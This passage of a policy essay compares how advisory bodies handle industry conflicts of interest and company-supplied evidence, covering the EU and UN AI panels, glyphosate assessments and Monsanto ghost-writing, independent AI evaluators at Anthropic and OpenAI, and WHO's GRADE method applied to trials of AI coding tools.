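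Excluding industry experts also requires deciding who counts as industry. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, a submission on the European Union's AI panel, that AI providers have spent years funding think tanks and academics, so the European Commission could not hope to manage conflicts of interest and had to eliminate them. This funding is a serious problem, but it also makes conflicts harder to eliminate. A ban on company employees would miss a professor whose laboratory depends on a company's grant, and extending the ban to everyone with such a grant might exclude a large share of the people who know the field.

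The European Union chose to exclude industry experts from its scientific panel, which advises on enforcing the AI Act. Under the EU's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025), an expert may not be an employee of any AI provider during the term of office, or have a contract with one, where that could affect the expert's independence. Experts publish declarations of interest, and the EU's AI Office can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules. The Commission announced 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. A strict rule makes particular sense here because the panel can alert the AI Office to risky models. A company could challenge a resulting decision in court on the ground that the experts were not impartial, which it could not do in the same way with a UN report.

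### Industry ties on the UN AI Panel

The UN AI Panel relies on disclosure of conflicts of interest, and its rules became firmer during the negotiations. A draft from June 2025 only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts (UN, 2025). The next UN draft made disclosure compulsory but dropped that phrase. The final UN General Assembly resolution allows no more than two members with the same affiliation and bars employees of the UN system, but not employees of AI companies.

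Oweke recalls that governments agreed widely that the Panel should be independent of big technology companies. Yet four of its forty members work mainly for large American ones. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. A broader count would add a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank that develops AI, and a co-founder of the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. Several academics on the Panel have also co-founded firms. Another member founded Alibaba's cloud business and now directs a research laboratory. Under the ozone rules, his earlier job would probably matter only if he still had shares or another current tie to the company.

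Conflicts may also come from sources other than companies. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a concern about an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

Four in 40 is a slightly smaller share than the three in 22 members of the ozone technology panel who work for manufacturers. The two panels differ more in what outsiders can find out about their members. The resolution does not require anyone to publish the members' declarations, and it does not specify who should review them or when a member should step aside. The public may therefore never see the declarations, even though the UN's FAQ cites disclosure, along with service in a personal capacity, as what keeps the Panel impartial.

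Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticised the Panel on these grounds a week after the report came out. It contained no declarations from individual members. It named the funders, which were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much each had given or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture. They want published declarations, and a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside. They also point to existing models: the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a committee review them. (The article itself discloses that Dignum sat on the UN body that proposed the Panel, and that the site publishing it has taken Omidyar money.)

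The funding drew more criticism that autumn. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The ozone rules would only partly address such ties. Members must name whoever funds their participation, but the list of interests to declare does not include the funder's other investments.

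Before governments settled on this design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a way to hear from companies without letting them write the main report. Their *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* called for a core committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Large developers, smaller firms and businesses that use AI would sit on a separate industry council. The council would meet at least three times a year and comment on the draft report, and it could add a footnote if all its members agreed. A similar council would represent civil society. Four working groups would provide material to the core committee, and each could include up to three experts with industry ties among its 15 to 20 members.

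This arrangement fits the differences between the ozone and tobacco cases fairly well. Engineers could help with technical questions in the working groups, where other experts would greatly outnumber them, while the people drafting the main report would not depend on a developer for their salaries. The footnote is probably less useful than it looks, since competitors would rarely agree unanimously except to object to costs that affect the whole industry.

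The UN now has a forum for technology executives, separate from the Panel. According to Common Dreams, the AI for Good Global Commission was due to hold its first meeting on 8 July 2026, with Salesforce's chief executive as a co-chair and Amazon's chief executive as a member. Salesforce also has its chief scientist on the Panel.

The Oxford proposal would exclude current employees and consultants who earn significant sums from companies, but it explicitly allows former employees. This is a sensible way to recruit people with inside knowledge. But AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares, and someone who left last year may still own enough to gain or lose a great deal from the report's conclusions. The ozone panel's rules already list shares among the interests that members must declare.

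## Relying on studies that companies supply: pesticides

A panel can bar company employees from membership and still depend on those companies for its evidence. Pesticide assessors have worked this way for decades. Most of what they know about a weedkiller's health effects comes from sponsor studies, which the product's manufacturer pays for and submits.

### Who pays and who tests

In most countries a company has to show that its pesticide is safe before selling it, and pay for the tests. Hardly anyone else has a reason to study a chemical that isn't on the market yet, and a two-year cancer test in rats can cost millions of dollars. If governments paid, taxpayers would be subsidising pesticide makers.

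Regulators list the tests they require, and international guidelines set details such as the minimum number of animals. The company then hires a laboratory to run the tests. Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2018) point out in *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides* that the company gives the authorities a summary as well as the results, so officials can start from the company's own interpretation of its data.

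The same studies go to the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), a group of outside experts who have advised since 1963 on how much residue people can safely eat. JMPR has no laboratories and asks companies and governments for data. It warns in its reports that most of its evaluations rest on unpublished proprietary studies, and asks national regulators not to approve a product based on a JMPR evaluation without the data owner's permission. Companies keep the studies secret largely because a rival could otherwise use them to get a copycat product approved without paying for tests.

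Regulators can reasonably defend this system because they can demand the data on every animal in a study, which a journal's referees rarely see, and because several sets of officials may check the same file. When a group of companies applied in 2019 to renew the European Union's approval of glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, four countries made the first assessment. Their report ran to about 11,000 pages, according to *Glyphosate*, a web page by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) then took comments from the public and other governments and reached their own conclusions. ECHA's committee does this routinely, and had adopted opinions on over 500 substances by 2022, according to the agency's reply to its critics (ECHA, 2022).

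But assessors can rely too heavily on the applicant. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) led an earlier EU assessment of glyphosate. In 2019 two researchers working for members of the European Parliament found that BfR had copied about half of its chapters on published health studies from the companies' application. BfR replied that assessors normally keep an applicant's text if they have checked it and agree with it. That may be true, but a reader could not tell which judgements BfR had reached itself.

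### What Good Laboratory Practice guarantees

In the 1970s American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest contract laboratories, had faked or botched many safety studies. The United States responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), and other countries adopted similar ones. A GLP laboratory writes a plan before each study, puts one person in charge of it and keeps the raw records. A separate unit inside the laboratory checks the work, and government inspectors visit. Fraud is still possible, but it takes more effort and leaves more traces.

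The careful record-keeping that GLP requires does not make a study well designed or its interpretation sound. Mie, Rudén and Grandjean re-examined the raw data from an industry-funded study of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide. The study's report had concluded that the chemical had no selective effect on the developing brain, but the data showed changes in one brain measurement at every dose, and the summary omitted them. The laboratory had also given some animals lead, which is known to damage the brain, to check that its behavioural tests could detect harm. The tests detected none, so they are poor evidence that chlorpyrifos is harmless.

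The best evidence on whether sponsors bias results in general comes from medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published a systematic review for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research, of 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Company-funded studies reported favourable results about 27 per cent more often (95 per cent confidence interval from 19 to 37 per cent). The usual checks of study quality did not explain the gap, and company-funded studies were better at keeping participants and doctors unaware of who got which treatment. Toxicologists use more standardised methods than drug researchers, so the effect may be smaller for pesticides. But the review suggests that a sponsor can influence results through its choice of comparisons, doses and outcomes while following every rule of good conduct.

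### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018, introduced glyphosate in 1974 as the active ingredient of Roundup. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. Other bodies soon disagreed, including the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), even though IARC is also part of WHO.

| Body | Question | Main evidence | Answer |
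|---|---|---|---|
| IARC, March 2015 | Can glyphosate, alone or in products, cause cancer? | Published papers and public government documents | Probably |
| EFSA, November 2015 | Is the active ingredient safe enough to approve? | Company studies, plus published papers | Unlikely to be a cancer hazard |
| JMPR, May 2016 | Do residues in food cause cancer? | Company studies, plus published papers | Unlikely |
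| ECHA, May 2022 | Can the active ingredient cause cancer? | Company studies, plus published papers | Evidence does not justify classifying it as a carcinogen |

A common explanation for the disagreement over glyphosate accounts for JMPR's conclusion quite well, but it can't account for ECHA's. The explanation is that IARC asked whether glyphosate could cause cancer at any dose, while the others asked whether it does so at the doses people get. But ECHA also leaves exposure out of its judgement, and it still disagreed with IARC.

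The use of different evidence explains more of the disagreement over glyphosate. Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has testified for people suing Monsanto, compared the studies of genetic damage used by IARC with those used by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sided with EFSA. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished company studies, 99 per cent of which found no damage. IARC relied mostly on published papers, about 70 per cent of which found damage. Many of the published papers tested whole products, which contain detergents and other ingredients, while the company studies mostly tested pure glyphosate, so both sets of results could be right. Journals are also more likely to publish positive findings, which would raise the share of published papers reporting damage.

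On cancer in animals, however, IARC and the regulators disagreed partly about the same mice. Monsanto had sponsored a study, finished in 1983, in which some mice ate feed containing up to 3 per cent glyphosate. Kidney tumours turned up in 1, 0, 1 and 3 males, in order of rising dose, out of about 50 in each group. IARC, which knew the study from EPA documents, tested for a trend across all four groups. The probability of so steep a rise by chance is about 3 per cent. Regulators gave more weight to comparing each treated group with the untreated one, and for the highest dose the corresponding probability is about 32 per cent. They added that the dose was enormous and that a few trends will appear by chance when toxicologists look at many tumours in many studies. (The single tumour in the untreated group matters a lot here. The first pathologist did not report it, and a consultant hired by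 Monsanto found it on re-examining the slides.)

The evidence in people is mixed. Some studies that asked cancer patients about past pesticide use found a link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. The largest study to follow healthy people forward in time, the Agricultural Health Study, found no link between glyphosate and lymphoma overall. Its 2018 results covered some 54,000 pesticide users in Iowa and North Carolina. The US government funded the study, so the case for glyphosate does not rest on company data alone.

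### An independent study under the same scrutiny

In 2025 the Ramazzini Institute, an independent laboratory in Bologna, reported that rats exposed to glyphosate from before birth developed leukaemia and other tumours, some at doses that EU regulators consider safe. The European Commission asked EFSA and ECHA to examine the raw data. It also promised to amend or withdraw glyphosate's approval immediately if the agencies changed their view, according to Environmental Health News' *Glyphosate safety faces renewed scrutiny after rat cancer study*.

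The agencies' long list of questions, with the institute's answers, is attached to the minutes of EFSA's *1st Working Group meeting on Global Glyphosate Study* (2026). The pathologists knew which animals had received glyphosate. The institute defended this as following standard advice from the US National Toxicology Program, because pathologists need to compare treated animals with controls. It had diagnosed leukaemia from the appearance of tissues alone, without blood tests. It also stressed that the study was not a GLP study for commercial purposes, and that its design covered prenatal effects and low doses, which the standard guidelines don't consider.

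The agencies also asked for records of tumours in untreated rats from the institute's earlier studies, to judge how unusual the new tumours were. The institute supplied them but asked EFSA not to publish them because they included unpublished data. Companies give a similar reason for keeping their own studies private.

On 8 September 2026 ECHA's committee concluded that the Ramazzini study did not change its view, as Henderson reported in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*. The committee's full reasons are due within a few months, and until then it is hard to say whether the agencies judged the study too harshly. Such scrutiny is reasonable, but company-sponsored studies need it too. A standard based on GLP and official guidelines also tends to favour those who can afford to follow them.

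### The review that Monsanto helped to write

In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* that found that glyphosate posed no health risk to people. Lawsuits against Monsanto later made its internal emails public. In one from February 2015, an employee proposed to save money on a new paper by having Monsanto write parts of it while outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", as California Insider quotes it. The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way.

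The email became public in 2017, but the EPA and others went on citing the review for years, according to AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*. The journal retracted the review only in late 2025. According to the campaign site GMWatch, an editor, Martin van den Berg, said that a paper by the historian Naomi Oreskes had prompted the retraction. He wrote in the retraction notice that the review's cancer conclusions were "based solely on unpublished studies from Monsanto" although other long-term studies existed, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*. He also wrote that Monsanto may have paid the authors without their disclosing it.

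Bayer replied that Monsanto's part did not amount to authorship and that the paper's acknowledgements had disclosed it. A group that includes university toxicologists and private consultants wants the journal to reverse its decision (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026, *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*).

The retraction is not strong evidence about whether glyphosate causes cancer. The EPA told The New Lede that it had reviewed more than 6,000 studies and would not rely on the paper in its new assessment (*Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). Regulators had the company studies that the paper reviewed. Doctors, journalists and foreign officials mostly did not, and a review signed by three outside scientists was one of the few ways they could learn what those unpublished studies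 contained, which is partly why ghost-writing it was useful to Monsanto.

### Where glyphosate stands in 2026

On 25 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto in a case brought by John Durnell, a Missouri man who blamed his cancer on two decades of using Roundup. A jury had awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no warning. The Court held that federal pesticide law bars failure-to-warn claims when the EPA has approved a label without requiring a cancer warning, as Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. The Court later sent a Californian's $28 million award back for reconsideration, according to Law360's *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell*.

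Most, but not all, of the remaining lawsuits rest on the missing warning. In *Bayer's Supreme Court Win in Roundup Case No 'Silver Bullet'*, Feeley and Wind (2026) caution against treating the litigation as over. Monsanto proposed a nationwide settlement in February that is meant to cover present and future claims.

The ruling makes the EPA's assessment matter more, because juries can no longer decide that the label should have warned of cancer. It may also make that assessment harder for outsiders to check. Lawyers got Monsanto's emails through these lawsuits, and with fewer lawsuits, similar emails might never become public.

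The EPA expects to finish its updated glyphosate assessment early in 2027 (Neeley, 2026, *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*). In September the agency agreed to coordinate research with the US health department, whose secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has campaigned against glyphosate for years. In November scientists at the National Institutes of Health, part of that department, released three analyses linking glyphosate to cancer. In *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer*, the Center for Biological Diversity (2026) welcomed them as a sharp break with the EPA. In *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, the blogger Health Nerd (2026) replied that they contained no new data and that the existing data did not support much of a link. Government funding avoids a company's conflict of interest, but there is a different conflict if the minister in charge has already promised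 a result.

The EU has approved glyphosate until 15 December 2033. Campaigners have challenged the approval in the EU's General Court, and Agir pour l'Environnement complains in *Glyphosate* (2026) that they were still waiting for a judgment at the end of October.

### Studies that never arrived

Regulators who check every page of a dossier can still miss a study the company left out. EU law requires applicants to submit all the safety studies they have performed. Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, tested whether companies comply. They identified animal studies of harm to the developing brain that companies had sent to the EPA, then looked for those studies in the EU files on the same pesticides.

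Mie and Rudén found 35 such studies for which they could compare the files. Companies had not disclosed 9 of them, or 26 per cent, to the EU authorities. For 7 of the 9, the researchers identified an actual or possible effect on regulation, such as a lower safe dose.

Some of the companies replied that they had done the studies to meet American requirements and had followed the EU's rules at the time. In the heading of its response, BfR said that manufacturers should submit all available studies on an active substance (BfR, 2023), so it agrees with Mie and Rudén on the principle. The count covers one kind of test, and nobody knows whether the result holds for others. It also can't include studies that companies sent to neither authority, so the true share of missing studies could be higher.

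### Registers, publication and retesting

The EU had already changed its rules by then. In 2017 more than a million people signed a petition to ban glyphosate and reform pesticide approval, and in March 2019 the General Court ruled that EFSA had been wrong to withhold glyphosate cancer studies. Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021, makes three main changes:

- Companies and laboratories must each notify EFSA of a study before it starts. If a study is missing from the register, or from the later application, the company needs a good reason or faces a delay of months.
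- EFSA publishes the studies soon after a valid application arrives. Companies can still ask it to withhold details such as manufacturing methods.
- The Commission can pay for new studies to check disputed evidence, but only in exceptional cases.

The register deals with the problem that Mie and Rudén found, because EFSA can notice when a study it knows about is not submitted. It works best when the company and the laboratory both report the study. Laboratories outside the EU must do so only if an agreement with their country requires it, so EFSA depends on the company alone to report many foreign studies.

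Publishing the studies has been easier than companies feared. Anyone may read them, but a rival cannot simply submit them to get its own product approved, so the original company keeps most of their commercial value.

There is little record so far of how the rules work in practice. The notification rules don't cover studies commissioned before March 2021, which still fill most files on older pesticides. The glyphosate application also predates the register. When the Ramazzini results appeared, the Commission asked its agencies to re-examine that study's data instead of paying for a new study, although glyphosate is among the most controversial pesticides.

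Mie and Rudén would go further and have authorities commission the tests, with companies presumably still paying for them. Companies would then no longer choose the laboratory or write the first draft of the results. The authority would also become responsible for a bad test, and would need more toxicologists than most agencies have.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Like pesticide companies, AI developers test their own products and write the reports. They also give some outsiders access. OpenAI, for example, has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, as a supplement to its own evaluations. AI testing has no general equivalent of GLP, and there is no public register of planned tests that would reveal when a company had dropped one with an unfavorable result.

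The agreements of autumn 2026 give evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a non-profit evaluator. Six METR staff work inside the company, which cannot veto their conclusions but can require redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

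METR's earlier work shows why it matters to see more than the company's own report. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research to be very low, based mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed what it could and could not discuss.

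*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what a public version can leave out. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

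Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers. Pesticide companies had a similar worry, which the EU could largely address by publishing studies but barring rivals from using them to get approval. That won't work for AI, because a competitor who reads about a better training method can use it without a regulator's approval. A UN panel that cites METR's report is therefore relying on METR's judgement of evidence the panel has not seen. EFSA, by contrast, can legally demand the studies behind an application and publish most of them.

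## Grading the strength of evidence: WHO guidelines

An assessor who has obtained every relevant study, including those a company would rather keep private, still has to judge how much confidence those studies justify together. For most of its history, WHO left that judgement to invited experts. Since 2007 it has expected its guideline writers to follow a written method.

### Relying on the top experts

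WHO's rules on expert advice date from 1951. In 2003 its senior management approved new instructions for departments to search for evidence systematically. Over the following months, Oxman, Lavis and Fretheim interviewed 29 directors or their delegates in 21 departments at WHO's headquarters for *The use of evidence in WHO recommendations* (2007). Sixteen of these departments issued recommendations, in close to 180 reports a year.

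None of the directors reported using the new instructions. Nearly all convened expert meetings, but only a few had used systematic reviews and one reported grading the quality of the evidence. One director said that meetings tended to settle on the lowest common denominator or on the views of a "strong" person at the table. Another saw no possible harm in following the department's advice, "since the recommendations were made by the top experts".

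The researchers also examined four guidelines, on HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and childhood illness. They chose guidelines on medical treatments because trials of these were likely to exist, so the sample should have shown WHO at its best. Three had no section on methods, and none explicitly linked its recommendations to evidence. Oxman was helping to develop the grading method that WHO later adopted, so he was not a neutral observer. But *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes a similar problem in a larger sample. Of 62 WHO documents indexed as guidelines in 2005, only two reported a systematic review.

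Even knowledgeable experts can summarise evidence badly. In 1992 Elliott Antman and colleagues compared trials of heart attack treatments with what textbooks and review articles had recommended at the time. Experts began recommending clot-dissolving drugs only years after the combined trials had shown that these drugs save lives. Many also kept recommending lidocaine, which the trials had not shown to save lives.

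### How a systematic review works

WHO responded to the criticism in 2007 by creating the Guidelines Review Committee, made up of staff and outside advisers. The committee examines each guideline at the planning stage and again before publication, and it can withhold approval at either stage. WHO's handbook requires a systematic review for each recommendation. The team doing the review must write down its method in advance, in enough detail for another team to repeat the work.

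WHO guidelines start with a question that names a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. One of the handbook's examples is how well the drug isoniazid prevents tuberculosis in children with HIV, compared with no preventive treatment. Such questions are hard to write well. According to *Common issues raised during the quality assurance process of WHO guidelines*, all 15 of the guideline proposals that the committee initially rejected between 2014 and 2017 had badly formulated questions.

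The reviewers then search research databases, as well as trial registers that may reveal unpublished studies. If they have the resources, they search in all six of WHO's official languages. A very broad search misses few studies but can return too many records to read. Two people separately check the records against criteria fixed beforehand, which makes it harder to drop a study because of its result.

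Next, they assess each study for bias. In a randomised trial, for example, they check whether the researchers could have known in advance which treatment the next patient would get. Finally, the reviewers combine the results into one estimate with a meta-analysis if the studies are similar enough, or describe the pattern in words if they are not.

### Rating certainty with GRADE

A review can be thorough and still find only poor studies, so WHO also adopted GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). An informal group of researchers began developing it in 2000, and over 110 guideline organisations now endorse it, according to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*.

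Reviewers rate their certainty about each outcome separately, because trials may show clearly that a drug prevents deaths but leave its effect on pain in doubt. "High" means that they are very confident the true effect is close to the estimate, and "moderate" that it is probably close. "Low" means that it may be substantially different, and "very low" that it probably is. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies starts at low. The reviewers then consider eight factors:

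| Factor | Change | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Down | Most of the studies have a serious flaw in design or conduct |
| Inconsistency | Down | Results differ a lot between studies without a good explanation |
| Indirectness | Down | The people, intervention, comparison or outcome differ from those in the question |
| Imprecision | Down | The range of likely effects is wide enough to support opposite decisions |
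| Publication bias | Down | Researchers have probably left unwelcome results unpublished |
| Large effect | Up | Bias is unlikely to explain an effect of this size |
| Dose–response | Up | More exposure goes with more effect |
| Direction of bias | Up | The remaining biases would have hidden the effect, not created it |

Only non-randomised evidence can move up, and only if there is no reason to move it down.

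The handbook gives an example of how far the rating of evidence from a randomised trial can drop. The question was whether freezing abnormal cells on the cervix stops them from coming back. In the only randomised trial, moderate or severe abnormalities recurred in 1 of 29 treated women and 2 of 31 untreated women. That would mean 30 fewer recurrences per 1,000 women, but the likely range was from 62 fewer to 230 more. All the women had also started with the mildest grade of abnormality. The reviewers lowered the rating one level for indirectness and two for imprecision, from high to very low.

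### Strong and conditional recommendations

WHO guideline panels judge the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. Nearly every informed person would want to follow a strong recommendation, while most would follow a conditional one but some reasonably would not. To choose between them, WHO tells panels to consider the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, people's values and the cost. A panel might recommend a proven drug only conditionally because some patients mind its side effects much more than others.

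Strong recommendations are harder to justify when the evidence is weak, because a panel that is unsure of a treatment's effects can hardly be sure that the benefits outweigh the harms. GRADE's developers allow five exceptions. For example, a panel may strongly recommend a treatment for a life-threatening illness if there is some sign that it works. A panel may also strongly recommend against a treatment with modest benefits that might cause a catastrophe, even if the evidence of catastrophe is poor.

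WHO panels often made strong recommendations outside these exceptions. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) covers guidelines issued from 2007 to 2012. Of 289 strong recommendations that panels had graded, 160 rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Ingold, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Going into the black box*, cite a finding that 84 per cent of such recommendations fit none of the exceptions.

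Some strong recommendations based on weak evidence are less alarming than they sound. One example in *Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines* is WHO's advice to invest in rural services so that health workers have decent living conditions, which few people would want to test in a trial first. But panels also have a tactical reason to label a recommendation strong. People with experience of WHO's guideline process told Ingold and colleagues that countries may not adopt a conditional recommendation and donors may not pay for it. The practice also occurs outside WHO. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, an audit of a set of national guidelines, found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations rested on low or very low certainty evidence or on no studies at all.

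### What the reform changed

The guidelines improved. Sinclair, Isba and colleagues (2013), in *World Health Organization Guideline Development*, compared ten guidelines that the committee had approved with ten older ones from the same departments. The average score for rigour rose from 31 to 68 per cent, and the score for editorial independence, which includes handling conflicts of interest, rose from 21 to 74 per cent. The assessors knew which guidelines were new, and standards might have risen anyway. However, three recent documents that had not gone through the committee scored about as badly as the old ones, which suggests the committee made a difference.

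Some departments avoided the committee by calling a guideline a "policy brief" or a "meeting report". One director told Sinclair and colleagues that the process was a "monstrous bureaucracy".

Expert opinion also continued to influence guidelines under the new procedure. Ingold, who worked for WHO, observed 16 meetings during the 2019 update of its guideline on HIV testing, and she and her colleagues interviewed 13 participants. The systematic reviews focused on whether each approach worked. The panel also cared a great deal about cost, fairness and whether people would accept the approach, but the reviews had found little on these, so members relied on their own experience.

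### Objections to GRADE

Critics complain that GRADE undervalues everything except randomised trials. In two of the four reviews for the HIV testing guideline, the reviewers found trials and didn't look for other kinds of study, which might have shown why an approach worked in one country and not in another. GRADE's defenders can reply that non-randomised evidence can be upgraded. Nobody has randomly assigned people to decades of smoking, but the effect on lung cancer is so large, and rises so clearly with the amount smoked, that the evidence could go from low to high. This reply is much weaker for smaller effects, which are more common in public health.

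Evidence about mechanisms has no rating-up factor of its own. There is good reason to be cautious about such evidence. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. In a trial by American researchers published in 1991, two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 of 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

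The method is also slow. Even before the committee existed, a WHO director told Oxman and colleagues, "You can't develop a guideline in less than a year". Reviewers can save time by updating an existing review. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simplified version of GRADE from some of its developers.

A more serious complaint is that the procedure makes personal judgements look objective. One person involved in the HIV guideline thought two panels could reach different recommendations from the same evidence. Others found the evidence tables so full of footnotes that important points got lost. In a letter to the BMJ, a reader objected that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies. The handbook warns against rating evidence mechanically, requires reviewers to explain each change to a rating, and doesn't claim to remove judgement.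 The best defence may be that critics could count WHO's 160 doubtful recommendations only because panels had begun, after the reform, to write down both the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the advice.

### Grading a trial of AI coding tools

In July 2025 METR published a randomised trial of how AI affects experienced programmers. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer). The developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20 per cent.

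GRADE applies to a body of evidence, so the reviewers need a question that also covers similar trials, such as whether AI coding tools, compared with no AI, help professional developers finish work faster. A real review would search for every relevant trial, but three other well-known ones are enough to show the method. Sida Peng and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot on freelancers, Elise Paradis and colleagues (2024) ran a trial inside Google, and Kevin Cui and colleagues (2024) combined experiments at Microsoft and two other companies.

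| Trial | Participants and work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers writing one small web server | 56% less time (21 to 89% less) |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers doing one assigned task | About 21% less time, with a wide range |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs | 26% more tasks finished (about 6 to 46% more) |
| METR | 16 developers working on their own projects | 19% more time (2 to 39% more) |

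All four are randomised, so the rating starts at high.

*Risk of bias.* Programmers always know whether they are using AI, but the rating can stay at high because the trials measured time or finished work. This knowledge would matter a lot if the trials had asked for opinions, as the mistaken beliefs of the developers in METR's trial show.

The ranges for Peng's trial and METR's don't overlap, so the rating drops to moderate for *inconsistency*. AI may help more with a small new program than with a large one that the developer already knows. Reviewers who found this explanation convincing could treat the two kinds of program as separate questions and avoid lowering the rating.

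*Imprecision.* Cui's experiments included thousands of developers, so there is no strong case for lowering the rating of the whole body of evidence. If the reviewers did split the question, METR's trial would probably be rated on its own and lose a level for imprecision. The handbook considers imprecision unlikely for measures such as time once a sample exceeds 400, and METR's trial had 16 people.

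Microsoft and Google sell AI coding tools, and they can run experiments on their own staff with no duty to register them or publish the disappointing ones. Four trials are too few for a statistical check for publication bias, but the handbook lets reviewers lower the rating if they suspect it. The rating here drops to low, although another team could reasonably leave it at moderate.

*Indirectness.* How direct the trials are depends on which tools the question is about. They are direct enough for the tools of 2022 to early 2025, and the final rating of the evidence for those tools is low. They are very indirect for the tools of late 2026, so the rating for current tools is very low. METR's developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic had released the next generation seven weeks before the results came out. The other trials tested even older systems.

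That rating would have been a useful warning. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, starting in August 2025, developers from the original group took 18 per cent less time with AI (from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). New recruits took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Citing the 2025 trial as proof that AI still slows programmers down means applying it to tools it didn't test. GRADE also makes it harder to quote Peng's 56 per cent alone, which a company selling the tools might want to do.

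But METR considered its new figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers were withholding tasks from the study that they didn't want to do without AI. As people come to depend on a tool, researchers struggle to find a fair comparison group, so the kind of evidence GRADE rates highest becomes harder to produce. WHO updates its living guidelines as results arrive, which can shorten the wait for a review but doesn't make the trial any faster.

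GRADE also makes poor use of change over time. A forecaster would want to know that the estimate moved from 19 per cent slower to 18 per cent faster within about a year, while a reviewer would normally record the difference as inconsistency or indirectness. The more current evidence on AI often comes from company records, such as those METR used to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026. Reviewers would initially rate this evidence low, and would probably downgrade it to very low because outsiders cannot check it. An old trial and a new internal figure could then get the same rating, which would not help a panel decide which to rely on.

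The most serious AI risks would also get a very low certainty rating, because nobody can run a trial in which people lose control of AI. A hurried reader might take "very low certainty" to mean "very low risk". In medicine, a panel can correct that impression by strongly recommending against something that might be catastrophic. The UN AI Panel could borrow GRADE's certainty ratings, but its mandate doesn't let it prescribe policy, so it would have to explain in words why poor evidence of a catastrophe can still be a reason to act.

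## Finding and correcting errors: the IPCC glacier mistake

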